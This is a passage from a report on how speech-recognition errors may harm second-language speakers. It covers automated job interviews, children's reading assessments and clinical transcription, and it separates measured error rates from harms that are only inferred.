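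An interview score can draw on hundreds of words, so a few wrong ones may matter little. Scoring software trained on imperfect transcripts may also learn to rely on the words that recognisers usually get right. Neither protection applies when a system has to recognise a street name or a payment. The interviews were also only for practice, so nobody missed out on a job because of an error.

Some interviews get no score, which is a separate problem. HireVue, which sells automated interviews, lists a "very strong accent" on its help page as a common cause of unusable transcripts. One answer with an unusable transcript can prevent the whole interview from being scored. The page doesn't cover how often this happens or what employers do next.

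HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* gives an average WER below 10% in English for Rev AI, the service the company uses. An employer who saw only that average would not know that the company had earlier reported a WER of 12 to 22% for non-native speakers, depending on their country, with the highest rate for speakers from China.

Automated interviews can also help applicants overall. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment research, adds that some applicants refused the AI interview or had technical failures, and that the experiment covered one provider and one type of job.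 The 12% is an average over all applicants, so those whom the agent misheard could still have been less likely to get an offer.

Errors can also affect how people judge a speaker. In *Lost in Transcription* (2026), viewers rated speakers and what they said lower when the subtitles contained recognition errors. The drop in ratings was the same for standard and non-standard American accents. If recognisers make more errors for L2 speakers, those speakers' ratings should fall more overall, but the experiment didn't measure this in real hiring.

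In interviews for *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), one applicant said that hiding an accent from an AI interviewer was itself stressful, and was frustrated that the accent could be the biggest barrier to getting the job. This is evidence that the applicant was distressed, but it doesn't establish that the accent led to a lost job offer.

### Inferred harm in classrooms and clinics

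In reading assessment, harm from recognition errors is still a prediction. *KIRA* (2026), which presents a reading test for children, warns that commercial classroom systems don't publish their accuracy and may misidentify children at risk of reading difficulties. An L2 child who reads "ship" correctly but pronounces it like "sheep" might get a lower score. The software could also replace a real misreading with the expected word, so that a child who needs help appears to read well. Researchers would need to compare automatic scores with teachers' assessments of the same L2 children to find out how often either happens. The search for this report found no published study of this kind for these classroom systems.

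Evidence of dangerous errors is stronger in clinical settings, but little of it concerns L2 speakers. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical speech recognition, cites a study in which automatic notes had a WER of 7.4%, against 0.4% for professional transcription. Many of the errors were clinically significant, such as naming the wrong drug or giving the wrong measurement. The study was not specifically about L2 speakers, so it shows that a single-digit WER can be unsafe for anyone.

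*Accents in Speech Recognition* describes a more relevant test from 2019, in which people asked Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant about the 50 medicines most often dispensed in the United States. Two of the three understood people with foreign accents less well. The assistants have changed a lot since then, and the test didn't measure whether misunderstandings led to the wrong treatment.

Hollands and colleagues worry about software that looks for signs of dementia in speech. Recognition errors could make a healthy L2 speaker's language look impaired, or hide signs of illness. However, their study measured transcription, not diagnosis. The audit of Indian psychiatric interviews likewise measured word errors, not their effect on patients' care.

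Hospitals are adopting AI scribes, which turn a conversation between doctor and patient into clinical notes. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, most published evaluations cover English-speaking patients in straightforward appointments. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* reports that no earlier published study had evaluated the results in multilingual clinics. Doctors can correct the notes before signing them, so not every recognition error reaches a patient's record. To measure the harm, researchers would need to count the wrong medicines, doses and symptoms that remain in signed notes, and compare the counts for native and non-native English speakers seen by the same doctors.
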